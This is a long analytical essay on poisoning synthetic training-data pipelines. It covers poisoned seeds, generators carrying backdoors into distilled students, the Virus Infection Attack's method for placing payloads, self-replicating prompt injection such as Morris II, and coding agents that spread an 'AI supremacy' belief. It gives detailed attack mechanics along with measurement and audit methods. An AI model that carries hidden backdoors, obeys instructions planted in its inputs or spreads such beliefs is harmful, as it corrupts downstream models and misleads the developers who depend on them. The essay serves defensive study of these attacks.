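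Their comparison of two kinds of poisoned seed is more informative. Both kinds were meant to make the classifier flag harmless questions that mention a particular AI product. When the seeds contained hidden instructions to the generator, the classifier flagged roughly 95% to 98% of the test questions. When the seeds contained only the product's name or related text, it flagged 6% to 9.5%. So ordinary imitation was a weak way to spread this kind of poison. However, the low figures are not estimates of c. Many variants may have kept the product's name, but they were still variants of real attacks, so training on them gave little basis for flagging the name itself.

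Rewriting weakens backdoors but doesn't reliably remove them. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite poisoned training samples, then trained four other models on the results. Averaged over five backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 74.6% with no rewriting to 41.0% with a simple paraphrase and 30.7% when the rewriter also saw similar harmless examples. These rates don't measure what share of the poison survived, because a student model can learn a backdoor from part of the poison and may comply with some harmful requests without any backdoor.

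A document pipeline can still have an easily overlooked loop. In MetaSynth, one model extracts keywords from the seed documents and another writes new documents from those keywords. As with CodecLM, a planted topic is more likely to get through than the attacker's wording. The system expands its keyword list after each new document, and in one version it also picks the next seeds from the documents most similar to those it has just generated. A planted topic could keep returning this way. Riaz and colleagues require each new seed to have a different topic label from the latest generated documents, which should limit the effect.

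Their finance data also leaned heavily towards cryptocurrency and sustainable investing, with no attacker involved. They suspect that the generator's own training was responsible.

### Evidence from poisoned demonstrations

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons Self-Instruct's seeds and counts the marked tasks, though a small one could easily have been missed. The closest evidence comes from in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training.

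A model can evidently learn an unwanted association from its prompt alone. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an average attack success rate of over 95% from poisoned examples or poisoned prompt wording, even though the examples were correctly labeled and the model was not fine-tuned.

That figure is a poor guide to c. In these tests, the attacker puts the trigger into a text and the model labels it. In a seed expansion run, the generator writes the text itself, so it has to produce the trigger before the payload can follow. The results are therefore more relevant to writing responses, where the generator sees complete examples, than to inventing new tasks.

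The proportion of poisoned examples also differs. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes three tests with 16 demonstrations each, in which researchers planted the trigger in either 8 or all 16 and changed the labels to match. An attacker who controls only a few seeds can't reach that proportion. With five poisoned seeds among 175, fewer than 1% of Self-Instruct's prompts would contain more than one of them. When a poisoned seed does appear in a prompt, the other seven examples would usually be normal, and the generator may well imitate the normal ones.

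### Attackers who run the generator themselves

In several well-known experiments, a clean generator also writes poisoned training data, but the attacker tells it what to write. These experiments are easy to mistake for evidence about seeds.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earliest of them, AutoPoison. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds a request to mention a brand or to refuse, and sends the result to GPT-3.5-turbo. The attacker then stores the response with the original instruction, so a reader of the sample sees a normal question with a fluent, slightly odd answer.

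Shu and colleagues replaced 1% to 10% of a training set with poison from a pool of 5,200 such samples, then fine-tuned small OPT models from Meta on the result. They found that this changed the models' behaviour without making them less fluent. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. Clean responses scored 3.90, generated brand mentions 4.86, and responses with the brand inserted by hand 7.38. The generated refusals scored 3.68, lower than the clean responses. A filter for clumsy writing would therefore probably miss most of this poison.

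Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, automated more of the work. Their program has a language model propose a natural-sounding trigger, write matching instructions and responses, and check each pair. It revises weak pairs up to three times and discards those that still fail. In one test the trained model should recommend McDonald's when a prompt mentions fast food, and in another it should claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. They mixed the poisoned pairs with 1,000 clean samples from Alpaca's dataset and measured these attack success rates:

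| Poisoned pairs | Recommendation: LLaMA-3.1-8B | Recommendation: Mistral-7B | Recommendation: Qwen-2.5-7B | False claim: LLaMA-3.1-8B | False claim: Mistral-7B | False claim: Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 46% | 31% | 25% | 61% | 13% |
| 50 | 66% | 74% | 63% | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 89% | 93% | 82% | 95% | 100% | 44% |
| 200 | 96% | 94% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 63% |

According to the paper's summary, 200 poisoned samples gave over 90% success, but Qwen reached only 63% in the second test. Ten samples still had a visible effect in most cases. The whole process took about 21 minutes and two cents' worth of calls to a commercial model, plus a little computing time for training.

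*PoisonForge* (2026) uses a similar procedure. GPT-4o writes a response that mentions the target, a second model scores how natural it looks, and the attacker keeps the best of up to three attempts that meet the requirements.

These experiments show that a clean generator will readily write a payload when asked, and that a small amount of such data can change a student. They don't measure how much poison a seed would produce, because the attacker in each case inspects or selects the finished samples and places them directly in the training set, so c doesn't affect the result. Such an attacker is more like someone who controls the generator's instructions than someone who edits one seed.

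Ten poisoned pairs among 1,010 is about 1%. For one seed in 175 to poison the same share of Self-Instruct's output, c would have to be about 0.18, and every marked task would need both the trigger and the payload. Getting both into every marked task is hard when the pipeline writes instructions and responses from separate prompts, as the picnic example shows.

### Measuring c in a particular pipeline

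Developers can estimate c themselves. They add a harmless marker, such as an invented brand name, to one seed, generate 1,000 tasks from prompts that contain that seed, and count how many tasks carry the marker. They then repeat the run with the unedited seed, because some markers will appear even when the seed doesn't contain them. The share of tasks with the marker in the first run minus the share in the second is an estimate of c.

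Suppose the marker appears in 63 tasks with the edited seed and in 3 without it. Then c is about 0.06, with a margin of roughly ±0.015, and the Self-Instruct formula gives a factor of about 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5 with the margin). The margin assumes the tasks are independent, so the developer should keep only one task from each call.

Finding no marked tasks in 1,000 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because c could still be as high as 0.003. For one seed in Self-Instruct, that would mean about five marked tasks in the full dataset.

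The developer should test a topic, a phrase and a format separately, and also test the response-writing prompt if the pipeline has one. If generated tasks return to the pool, the developer should also use a marked one as the demonstration, to find out whether the marker spreads less from copies than from the original. A generator that readily copies a brand name may refuse to copy unsafe advice, so a value of c measured with a harmless marker may be too high for some payloads.

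## Checking whether a poisoned generator passes its poison on

A developer with clean seeds may still use a generator that someone else has poisoned, such as an open model from a public site. The main evidence on whether the poison reaches the synthetic data comes from Liang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), who poisoned generators with standard methods. Most of the attacks worked well when tested directly, but the generators wrote almost no poisoned samples because ordinary queries rarely involve the poisoned subject. This protection weakens if the attacker can influence the queries.

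### The experiment

The study's setup involves two developers. The first trains a model on data that contains poison. The second collects queries from public datasets, real users or crowdworkers, has the model answer them, and trains a new model on the results. The attacker can alter the first developer's training data but cannot control the second developer's queries.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned their LLaMA-3 model for three epochs on 5,000 or 4,000 samples. At a poisoning rate of 2%, 100 or 80 of those samples were poisoned. They then had each poisoned model answer queries from unused parts of the same datasets and counted the responses that contained the payload.

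They tried two kinds of attack. The first has no trigger and plants a hostile opinion of Donald Trump, a false value for the constant e, or the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. (The paper describes the Trump attack as making the model positive about him, but the planted statements it lists are all negative.) They planted each statement either as standalone text or as a question with an answer. The second kind is a backdoor, for which they used five published methods (BadNet, CTBA, MTBA, Sleeper Agent and VPI) to make the model comply with harmful requests, reply negatively or refuse when the trigger is present.

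That makes 21 combinations of method and goal. The table shows ten of them, with amplification factors calculated from the 2% poisoning rate.

| Attack | Attack success rate of the generator | Infection rate of its samples | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value of e, standalone text | 84.21% | 1.10% | 0.55 |
| False value of e, question and answer | 100% | 0.22% | 0.11 |
| Opinion of Trump, standalone text | 36.58% | 0.00% | 0 |
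| Opinion of Trump, question and answer | 100% | 0.20% | 0.10 |
| OpenAI recommendation, question and answer | 5.26% | 0.06% | 0.03 |
| BadNet, harmful requests | 85.86% | 0.05% | 0.03 |
| CTBA, negative replies | 100% | 0.45% | 0.23 |
| MTBA, refusals | 96.50% | 0.25% | 0.13 |
| Sleeper Agent, refusals | 54.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| VPI, negative replies | 98.00% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

All 21 infection rates were below the 2% poisoning rate, and the median was 0.05%. The paper's text gives infection as below 0.1%, referring to a graph of infection at different poisoning rates. But in the paper's tables, which are safer to quote, nine of the 21 rates are above 0.1% and the highest is 1.10%.

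The OpenAI recommendation attack is a poor test of whether poison spreads, because it barely worked on the generator. The standalone version had a success rate of zero.

Some of these numbers are also based on very few cases. Judging by the percentages, Liang and colleagues tested the false value of e with 19 prompts, so 84.21% would be 16 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 97%. The infection rates are consistent with 5,000 generated responses for the attacks without triggers and 4,000 for the backdoors. In the VPI row, 0.02% would then be a single response. Even if none of 4,000 responses is poisoned, the true rate could be as high as about 0.07%, or some 700 samples in a dataset of a million.

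The count may also be too low. The paper's formal definition of success requires the payload to appear word for word in the response. If the researchers counted infected samples the same way, they would have missed hostile remarks about Trump that were worded differently.

### Why so little gets through

To explain the result, Liang and colleagues searched three datasets for queries relevant to their poisoned subjects. In Tulu-3, a general instruction dataset, they checked two subjects. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

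| Dataset | Queries | Relevant share | Relevant queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, one subject | 939,343 | 0.09% | about 850 |
| Tulu-3, another subject | 939,343 | 0.24% | about 2,250 |
| HH-RLHF (alignment) | 160,800 | 0.23% | about 370 |
| OpenO1 (reasoning) | 3,201,061 | 0.00% | fewer than about 160 |

In the infection-rate formula from the first section, t is now the share of queries on the poisoned subject, and a, the attack success rate on those queries, replaces c. If u, the share of all other responses that contain the payload, is zero, the infection rate is t × a. With t at 0.09%, an attack that always works infects 0.09% of the samples, or four or five responses in 5,000, and one that works half the time infects 0.045%. The real rate could be lower, because researchers choose test prompts likely to elicit the payload, while an ordinary query may mention the subject only in passing.

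In a short summary of the work, Liang (2026), in *VIA*, describes the poison as diluted among normal synthetic samples. That describes the outcome well, but it could suggest that generation itself cleans the data. Suppose a developer uses the generator with the Trump payload to build a political news assistant, and 30% of the queries mention Trump. At 100% success, about 30% of the samples would be infected, an amplification factor of 15. (The 30% is invented.)

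The results are very different when the queries do cover the poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the attack targeted as many tasks as possible, without trying to be stealthy. The poisoned generator gave biased answers to 69.2% of samples from the tasks used to train the student, and the student then gave biased answers 73.6% of the time. The formula predicts roughly this, since t is close to 100%.

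An attacker can also aim for high coverage with a backdoor by building its triggers from words they expect in the developer's queries. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) presents backdoors of this kind, designed to survive when a student learns from a poisoned generator. The attacker only has to guess roughly what the developer will ask, which is not hard if many developers use the same public datasets.

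Before comparing studies, it helps to check how many of the queries contained the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), students trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained it. That share is more than 20 times the largest topic share that Liang and colleagues found. *Inherited or Learned?* also notes that a student might learn the backdoor from those examples rather than inherit it from the generator. A developer whose queries contain no triggers should not expect the same transfer.

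### What query coverage doesn't explain

The 1.10% infection rate for the false value of e, about 55 responses in 5,000, is too high for this explanation. The researchers drew the test queries from OpenO1, where the share of relevant queries rounds to zero. Even the largest share they found anywhere, 0.24%, would allow only 12 infected responses. Accidental matches are an unlikely cause because the unpoisoned model produced no infected samples. The payload must have appeared mostly in answers to questions that weren't about e.

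This may be because the attack planted the false value as standalone text, so the model didn't learn to link it to a particular question and might include it in other mathematical answers. The question-and-answer version had a lower infection rate, 0.22%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The backdoor results have a similar gap. Those tests used Alpaca's data, which is not among the datasets searched for relevant queries, and the paper doesn't report how often the triggers occur in it. A rare trigger might not occur at all, in which case the 18 or so infected responses in the CTBA row came from queries without it. Some of those responses could be normal negative replies, but the backdoor table has no row for an unpoisoned model to compare them with.

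Query coverage is still a good explanation for why generators with success rates near 100% generally wrote so few infected samples. But it doesn't set a firm limit on the infection rate, because the payload can also leak into other answers.

### Would more poison help?

Liang and colleagues' claim that even a 40% poisoning rate would not help is too strong. The attacker may not be able to change t, but a and u both depend on how the generator was trained.

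More poison can raise a, the attack's success rate, only as far as 100%. If it raised the rate from 50% to 100% at a topic share of 0.09%, infection would double from 0.045% to 0.09%. After that, more poison of the same kind could not increase infection by raising a. The claim is roughly right for an attack like the Trump question-and-answer version, which already succeeded in every test at 2%.

The effect on u could be much larger, because u applies to nearly all queries. If heavy poisoning made the payload appear in 1% of unrelated answers, infection would rise from 0.09% to about 1.1%. It is unknown whether 40% poison would do this, but the false value of e shows that leaks of this size can occur at 2%.

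Liang and colleagues support their claim with a map of the queries. The map shows that relevant queries are rare, which is evidence about t, but it can't show what a heavily poisoned generator would write in answer to the other queries. Their graph of infection at different poisoning rates is better evidence. They report that infection stayed below 0.1% in that graph, which supports the narrower claim that infection stayed low over the range they tested. But their tables, all at a 2% poisoning rate, already include infection rates above 0.1%.

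More poison may not make an attack more successful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe sets of poisoned examples that failed to teach a backdoor on their own but taught it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their account, the clean examples help the model link the unusual behaviour to the trigger. With too few of them, a model might instead learn to produce the payload with or without the trigger, which would raise u. This last point is speculation, and a dataset with 40% poison would still contain plenty of clean examples.

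The attacker could also switch to the modified poison from the first section, whose payload appears in unrelated answers and so no longer depends on t.

### A low infection rate can still matter

At the same infection rate, a larger dataset contains more infected samples. If a developer had the poisoned generator answer all 939,343 queries in Tulu-3, and 0.09% of them were relevant to the attack, a perfect attack would produce about 850 infected samples. In the AutoBackdoor experiments, 200 poisoned pairs were usually enough to implant a backdoor, though they were mixed with only 1,000 clean samples. It is uncertain whether 850 would be enough among nearly a million, but the low rate alone doesn't rule it out.

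Liang and colleagues concluded from the low infection rates that students were unlikely to be affected, but their tables give no success rates for students. (A separate test over five generations does follow the models trained on its output.)

Counting payloads would also miss influence that leaves no visible trace, so an infection rate of zero shows only that the payload the auditor looked for was absent. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes training data that contained no explicit bias but made students more biased. This differs from ordinary poisoning because the generator had to be misaligned and prompted with the bias. The effect also depended on which model wrote the data. Data from an OLMo generator raised OLMo-2-7B's bias score by 13.54 points, while data from a Llama generator lowered it by 2.69.

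### When the attacker can influence the queries

Everything in this part is inference. Liang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not control the queries, and their generator wrote responses but not instructions.

The assumption is doubtful even for some of the query sources they list, such as real users and crowdworkers. Suppose a developer collects 50,000 logged prompts, 0.09% of which concern the poisoned subject. An attacker would need to add about 970 prompts to raise that share to 2%. Removing duplicates or limiting prompts per account would make that harder.

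In a pipeline like Self-Instruct, a few seeds could have the same effect. They can be ordinary questions about the subject with accurate answers and no payload, so a reviewer would have little reason to reject them. As the generator imitates these seeds, the subject takes up more of the query set. If the generator is already poisoned, it supplies the payload when it answers.

The simplified model of the Self-Instruct loop from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. In the model, c is the chance that one demonstration on the subject leads to a new task on it. The table shows the share of generated tasks that are on the subject, ignoring any that would have appeared anyway. If the attack always works on those tasks, this share is also the infection rate.

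| Seeds on the subject, out of 175 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.43% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.57% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.95% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

At c = 0.1, one seed would produce nearly five times the infection possible at a topic share of 0.09%. Five seeds would raise infection to 2.1%, slightly more than the 2% poisoning rate in the generator's training data. Generating synthetic samples would then no longer dilute the poison.

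This attack needs both the seeds and a poisoned generator. The attacker might publish a poisoned model and contribute to a public seed collection, but would have to hope that the same developer uses both. With a clean generator, the extra questions would mostly get normal answers, as in the picnic example.

A backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to pass on this way, because the attacker's seeds would have to contain the trigger and the generator would have to copy it exactly into new queries. A reviewer is also more likely to notice a strange string than an ordinary question about a politician.

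It is less clear what happens when the poisoned generator also writes the queries. Liang and colleagues trained their models to respond to a given query, so there is no obvious reason why the question-and-answer attacks would make a model ask about the poisoned subject more often. Standalone text might, since it isn't tied to any query.

A researcher could settle much of this with a small experiment: add five ordinary questions about Trump to Self-Instruct's seeds, and have a generator with the Trump payload write both the instructions and the responses. Repeating the run without those five seeds, and then with an unpoisoned generator, would separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of the poisoned training.

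## Testing for poison that copies itself into generated samples

Poison that copies itself can appear in generated samples even when the developer's prompts are unrelated to its subject. An attacker can plant an instruction in a seed that tells the generator to repeat the instruction in whatever it writes, or train the generator to insert the payload into answers about other subjects. The evidence for the first method comes mostly from email assistants and coding agents, not data pipelines. For the second, Liang and colleagues measured infection rates of up to 87.82% from a 2% poisoning rate, though they tested only one model.

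### Instructions hidden in a seed

A generator receives the developer's instructions and the seed in the same prompt, so it may follow a command in the seed as if the developer had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A self-replicating prompt also contains an instruction to copy the whole text, including that instruction, into the output. If the output later becomes part of another prompt, a model can copy the text again.

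The best-known example is Morris II, a worm from 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes its text as having three parts: wording meant to give it priority over other instructions, a request to reproduce the text, and a payload. It targeted email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and later added some of them to the prompt for a new email. The assistant could then copy the poisoned message into that email, along with sensitive details from the victim's mail, and send both to the next assistant. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. This was a controlled experiment, and nobody observed the worm on public email systems.

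A self-replicating prompt spreads further than other text the generator copies only if the pipeline puts generated text back into a prompt. A pipeline that rewrites each document once produces at most one infected rewrite per poisoned document, however faithfully the generator follows the instruction. If the pipeline also splits pages into short passages and rewrites each one separately, as Graf and colleagues did with passages of at most 225 words, an instruction in one passage can't affect the rest of the page.

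If generated text returns to a prompt, the difference is large. Suppose one of Self-Instruct's 175 seeds contains a self-replicating instruction, and a new task contains the instruction 90% of the time when the prompt has at least one copy. The table shows the results of applying the simplified model of the loop to three designs.

| Design | Share of generated tasks that carry the instruction |
|---|---|
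| Three seeds per prompt, no reuse (as in Alpaca) | 1.5% |
| Six seeds per prompt, no reuse | 3.1% |
| Six seeds and two generated tasks per prompt (Self-Instruct) | about 88% |

The 90% is invented, and the last figure is an average that assumes copies work as well as the original. If the program first drew the poisoned seed late in the run, the share would be lower.

Self-Instruct would have been a poor target. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so it tended to continue text rather than follow commands. The duplicate filter would also have caught long passages copied from one instruction to another. If two instructions share a 38-word passage and each has 16 other words, their overlap score is at least 38/54, or 0.70, so the filter rejects the second. A shorter passage could get through, as could one in the outputs, which the filter doesn't compare. A developer who runs the same loop today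 with a model trained to follow instructions has more reason to worry.

### Tests on agents and on data pipelines

Recent models vary a lot in how readily they pass such text on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project. One agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) gave it a belief and an urge to spread it. The researchers used another model to rewrite this prompt repeatedly, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly argued for the belief at the end.

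A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. A brand mention in seed data also looks harmless, so a generator that doesn't follow an instruction to spread dangerous advice might still repeat an advertisement.

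Two other findings are more reassuring. Agents with no task or identity were more susceptible, but a generator in a pipeline normally has a specific task. A brief warning in the system prompt also stopped nearly all the spread. A developer can easily add a similar warning that tells the generator to treat seeds as material to work from and ignore any commands in them. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the warning on agents, so its effect on a generator that processes millions of seeds is unknown.

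At least one group has used such a warning while preparing data. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in attacking email assistants, whose organisers had a language model label the submitted emails by whether they contained instructions to the assistant. In the labelling prompt, they warned the model not to be fooled by emails written to make it report that they contained no instructions. The organisers therefore expected the problem, but the warning doesn't show how often the model would have been fooled without it.

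The closest test of self-copying poison on a data generator is the safety-classifier experiment by Huang and colleagues. Instructions hidden in the seeds made Gemini models write samples of the attacker's choosing. This was prompt injection without self-replication, because the instructions weren't meant to copy themselves into the samples. Claude and GPT models refused to expand the seeds, but this is weak evidence that they resist hidden instructions because the seeds were openly harmful requests.

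Graf and colleagues also tested a kind of poison in which the answer to a question repeated the question word for word. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the pages, the repetition survived in 1.0% of 310 documents, or about three. This result is useful for ordinary rewriting, but the text contained no instructions for the rewriter. A direct command might survive more or less often.

No published experiment seems to have put a self-replicating instruction into the seeds of a training-data pipeline and followed it through the generated samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a figure of one in five for email, but this comes from one configuration of another system, so it is a weak basis for estimating c, the chance that one poisoned demonstration marks a new task. If c were 0.2, the Self-Instruct formula would give an amplification factor of 2. *Autonomous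 LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that the position of injected text in the prompt affects whether an attack works, so c could differ considerably even between two data pipelines.

### How the Virus Infection Attack works

The second route starts with the generator's training data. An ordinary poisoned sample pairs the payload with a question about the payload's subject. In the Virus Infection Attack, Liang and colleagues instead insert the payload into the answer of a normal training sample, such as a travel itinerary. The generator may then learn that the payload can appear in answers about anything.

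The attacker has to decide where in the answer to insert the payload and what text to put around it. To formalise this, the paper divides the original answer into an opening, which ends with a chosen phrase, and the rest. The poisoned answer has the same opening, then the payload with its surrounding text, then the same rest. For a given query, the objective is to maximise:

log P(payload appears in a new answer) + log P(poisoned answer) − log P(original answer)

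The first term is the attacker's real goal. The second rewards a generator for learning the poisoned answers, and the third penalises it for still giving the original ones. The last two can be combined. Both answers start with the same opening, so its probability cancels out, which leaves:

log [ P(payload | opening) × P(rest | opening, payload) / P(rest | opening) ]

The vertical bar means "given". Each of the three probabilities corresponds to a design choice:

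- P(rest | opening) is low when the opening doesn't make the original continuation predictable. The attacker should therefore insert the payload after a phrase that many different things can follow.
- P(payload | opening) is higher when the payload fits the context, so the attacker can write a lead-in for it.
- P(rest | opening, payload) is higher when the answer can resume naturally, so the attacker can also write a link back to the original subject.

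To choose the phrase, Liang and colleagues count how often each short phrase occurs in a dataset and how often its most common continuation follows it. The score is:

log (occurrences of the phrase) − log (occurrences of the phrase with its most common continuation)

Suppose two phrases each occur 1,000 times. The most common continuation of the first occurs 500 times, so the phrase's score is log 2, or about 0.7. The most common continuation of the second occurs only 20 times, so its score is log 50, or about 3.9. The attacker would prefer the second phrase.

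According to the paper, good insertion points are both frequent and unpredictable, but the score mainly measures unpredictability. A phrase that occurs 100,000 times and has the same continuation half the time scores only 0.7, while one that occurs ten times with ten different continuations scores 2.3 (log 10), the maximum for ten occurrences. Frequency matters mostly because it limits how high a score can go. The paper's chart of scores for Tulu-3 avoids this problem in practice by covering only the 50 most frequent three-word phrases.

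The paper calls the text around the payload a shell. The simple version is a pair of quotation marks. In the other version, a language model writes one passage to lead into the payload and another to lead out of it. The attacker can also choose samples whose subject is close to the payload's, such as an answer about leadership for a political remark.

### Where the derivation is heuristic

Liang and colleagues say in the checklist submitted with their paper that they provide a complete and correct proof. Their derivation explains why the method might work, but several of its steps are inadequate as proof.

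The most serious problem is that the first term of the objective disappears. The paper assumes that the generator has learned its poisoned training data perfectly, so the payload is certain to appear for a poisoned query and the term becomes log 1, which is 0. But the attack is supposed to work on new queries, whose answers the generator has never seen. The rest of the objective describes how easily the generator can learn the payload in its chosen place, and the paper doesn't derive how often the payload will then appear in answers to new queries.

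The paper also replaces the poisoned generator with a clean one in P(rest | opening). This substitution is valid only if poisoning never makes the original continuation more likely. That assumption seems reasonable where the attacker inserted the payload, but the paper asserts it without proof.

One inequality in the paper's derivation is backwards. The derivation multiplies a probability by a number between 0 and 1 and concludes that the result is at least as large as the original, when it can't be larger. The error is harmless because the paper only needs to show that an answer containing the phrase, the shell and the payload also contains the payload, which is obvious.

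The phrase score is the roughest approximation because it uses only counts of a short phrase across the dataset, while P(rest | opening) depends on the query and everything written so far. The derivation also introduces the phrase's own frequency halfway through without a good reason. The paper defines the continuation as everything after the phrase, but two answers rarely end identically, so almost every count would be 1 and the score would just measure frequency. The researchers presumably counted a shorter continuation, but the formula doesn't specify its length.

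The paper acknowledges that choosing the phrase and the shell separately may miss the best combination. The attack may still work despite these limitations, but the evidence for the phrase search has to come from the experiments.

### Infection rates from a 2% poisoning rate

The experiments used the same generator, payloads and clean queries as the tests of ordinary poisoning, in which the highest infection rate was 1.10%. The table shows infection rates first, then the attack success rates of the poisoned generators.

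| Where and how the payload was inserted | Infection: Trump | Infection: e | Infection: OpenAI | Success: Trump | Success: e | Success: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 1.30% | 0.16% | 0.36% | 43.90% | 94.74% | 0.00% |
| End of the answer | 77.96% | 0.22% | 73.38% | 70.73% | 89.47% | 94.74% |
| Random place | 65.14% | 40.38% | 66.74% | 56.09% | 89.47% | 84.21% |
| After a three-word phrase | 72.44% | 28.68% | 66.14% | 26.82% | 89.47% | 73.68% |
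| After a four-word phrase | 85.64% | 62.38% | 87.82% | 53.65% | 94.74% | 68.42% |
| Three-word phrase, related samples | 57.92% | 57.48% | 58.00% | 46.34% | 100% | 63.15% |
| Three-word phrase, related samples, model-written shell | 22.98% | 14.48% | 58.00% | 78.04% | 100% | 84.21% |

The four-word version had the highest infection rate for all three payloads. Its amplification factors were about 43, 31 and 44, where the maximum at this poisoning rate is 50. About 4,280 of 5,000 generated answers would contain the remark about Trump, although only 100 training samples did.

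The last row, for the model-written shell, should be compared with the row above it rather than the four-word row, because it builds on the three-word version with related samples. The shell cut infection from 57.92% to 22.98% for Trump and from 57.48% to 14.48% for e. The table shows no change for OpenAI, but the paper gives the rate without the shell as 58.00% in one place and 58.94% in another, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

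The rates may be lower because a model writes a different lead-in for each sample, which gives the generator less of a fixed pattern to learn. The lowest rate with this shell is still seven times the poisoning rate.

About 2% of the training answers contained the payload, so a generator that imitated its training data exactly would put the payload in about 2% of its own answers. It is not obvious why the payload appeared in 60% or 80% of generated answers instead.

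One possible explanation is how the generator chooses words. Suppose the payload follows a certain phrase 2% of the time, and hundreds of ordinary continuations each follow it less than 1% of the time. A generator that samples in proportion to these probabilities will insert the payload 2% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely continuation will insert it every time. This would also explain why unpredictable phrases make good insertion points.

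This explanation is speculative. The paper's description of its settings doesn't give the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a generator favours likely words. The explanation also works less well for payloads at the end of an answer, where the generator's most likely next step is to stop.

### Backdoors and the mixed variant

Liang and colleagues also applied the attack to the five backdoor methods, each with three goals. For these attacks, the payload is a written description of the behaviour (see the first section). The mixed variant leaves half of the poisoned samples in their ordinary form and inserts the payload into unrelated answers in the other half. The table gives averages over the five methods, calculated from the paper's results.

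| Goal of the backdoor | Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Virus Infection Attack | Mixed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | Infection rate | 0.04% | 53.8% | 44.4% |
| | Generator's success rate | 86.5% | 89.5% | 82.6% |
| Reply negatively | Infection rate | 0.18% | 60.3% | 64.5% |
| | Generator's success rate | 83.5% | 48.2% | 93.9% |
| Refuse | Infection rate | 0.13% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
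| | Generator's success rate | 89.7% | 45.9% | 93.4% |

The Virus Infection Attack's infection rates ranged from 21.97% to 66.65% across all 15 combinations. The attack made the backdoors for negative replies and refusals much less reliable in the generator. The mixed variant, which adds back examples of the behaviour, restored their success rate.

The mixed variant contained half as many inserted payloads as the standard attack, 40 instead of 80 in about 4,000 samples, yet its infection rate was slightly higher for two of the three goals. An auditor therefore can't assume that halving the number of poisoned samples would halve the infection rate.

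Success rates for harmful requests barely changed, but that may be weak evidence about the attack. The rate was 85.86% for three of the ordinary backdoors and one of the modified ones. The table includes no unpoisoned model for comparison, so this could be how often the model complied with harmful requests without any poisoning. The researchers used a pretrained LLaMA-3 without safety training and fine-tuned it on Alpaca's data.

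The paper says that the success rate of the attacks without triggers dropped for both the Trump and the OpenAI payloads. But in its table, the OpenAI rate rose from 5.26% with ordinary questions and answers to 68.42% in the four-word version, so the Virus Infection Attack made a failed attack work for that payload.

A high success rate in the generator doesn't guarantee a high one in the student. Liang and colleagues make this point about the mixed variant, in which the student trains on generated answers with the payload inserted and so has the same difficulty as a generator trained on the standard attack.

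### How far to trust the numbers

The paper gives fairly strong evidence that inserting a payload into unrelated training answers can make a generator repeat it in unrelated answers. The repetition rate rose from about 1% or less to tens of per cent in most versions, for several payloads and backdoors. The evidence for the phrase search, the part that takes the most work, is much weaker.

Inserting the payload at the end of the answer, which requires no analysis, gave a higher infection rate than the three-word search for two of the three payloads. Inserting it at a random place did too, although the difference for OpenAI was only 0.6 points. The four-word search gave higher rates than both of these methods. But moving from three words to four more than doubled the infection rate for e, from 28.68% to 62.38%, and the theory doesn't predict such a large effect. The increase could be due to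 the four-word phrases or to chance differences between training runs.

Repeated runs would help separate these explanations, but the main tables have no error bars. According to the paper's checklist, the researchers reported them only for a subset of experiments because of the cost. With 5,000 answers, the margin of error from sampling is about one percentage point, but this doesn't include variation between training runs. The success rates are less precise. Judging by the percentages, they come from 41 test prompts for Trump and 19 for OpenAI, so a Trump rate near 50% has a margin of about 15 points.

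The experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter generator. A larger model, or one that received more clean training after the poison, might behave differently. The queries also came from the same datasets as the training samples. A developer with different queries might get fewer infected answers, because the phrases that preceded the payload in training might be less common, but the experiments did not test this.

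The infection rate also counts all mentions of the payload equally. In one generated sample in the paper, the model gives the false value of e, then adds that this is the value of π. In another, it disparages Trump, then advises focusing on history instead of opinions about living people. If the count depends on the payload text, both samples are infected, although a student might learn something different from each. Liang and colleagues highlight such passages as neutralising the payload but don't report how common they are.

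According to the abstract, attacks succeed about as often in students as in the poisoned generators. As with the ordinary attacks, the main tables give no success rates for students, so the only support for this claim is the separate test over five generations.

### A test for recurring phrases

An auditor can look for this kind of poison by checking for text that recurs in answers to unrelated queries, even without knowing the payload. If a generator repeats the same sentence in answers about tax, astronomy and gardening, the queries can't be the cause.

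1. Collect about 2,000 queries that the auditor has checked, spread evenly over 20 or so unrelated topics. Take them from more than one dataset.
2. Have the generator answer them with the settings the pipeline uses. Repeat the run at a low temperature, in case the payload appears only when the generator favours its most likely words.
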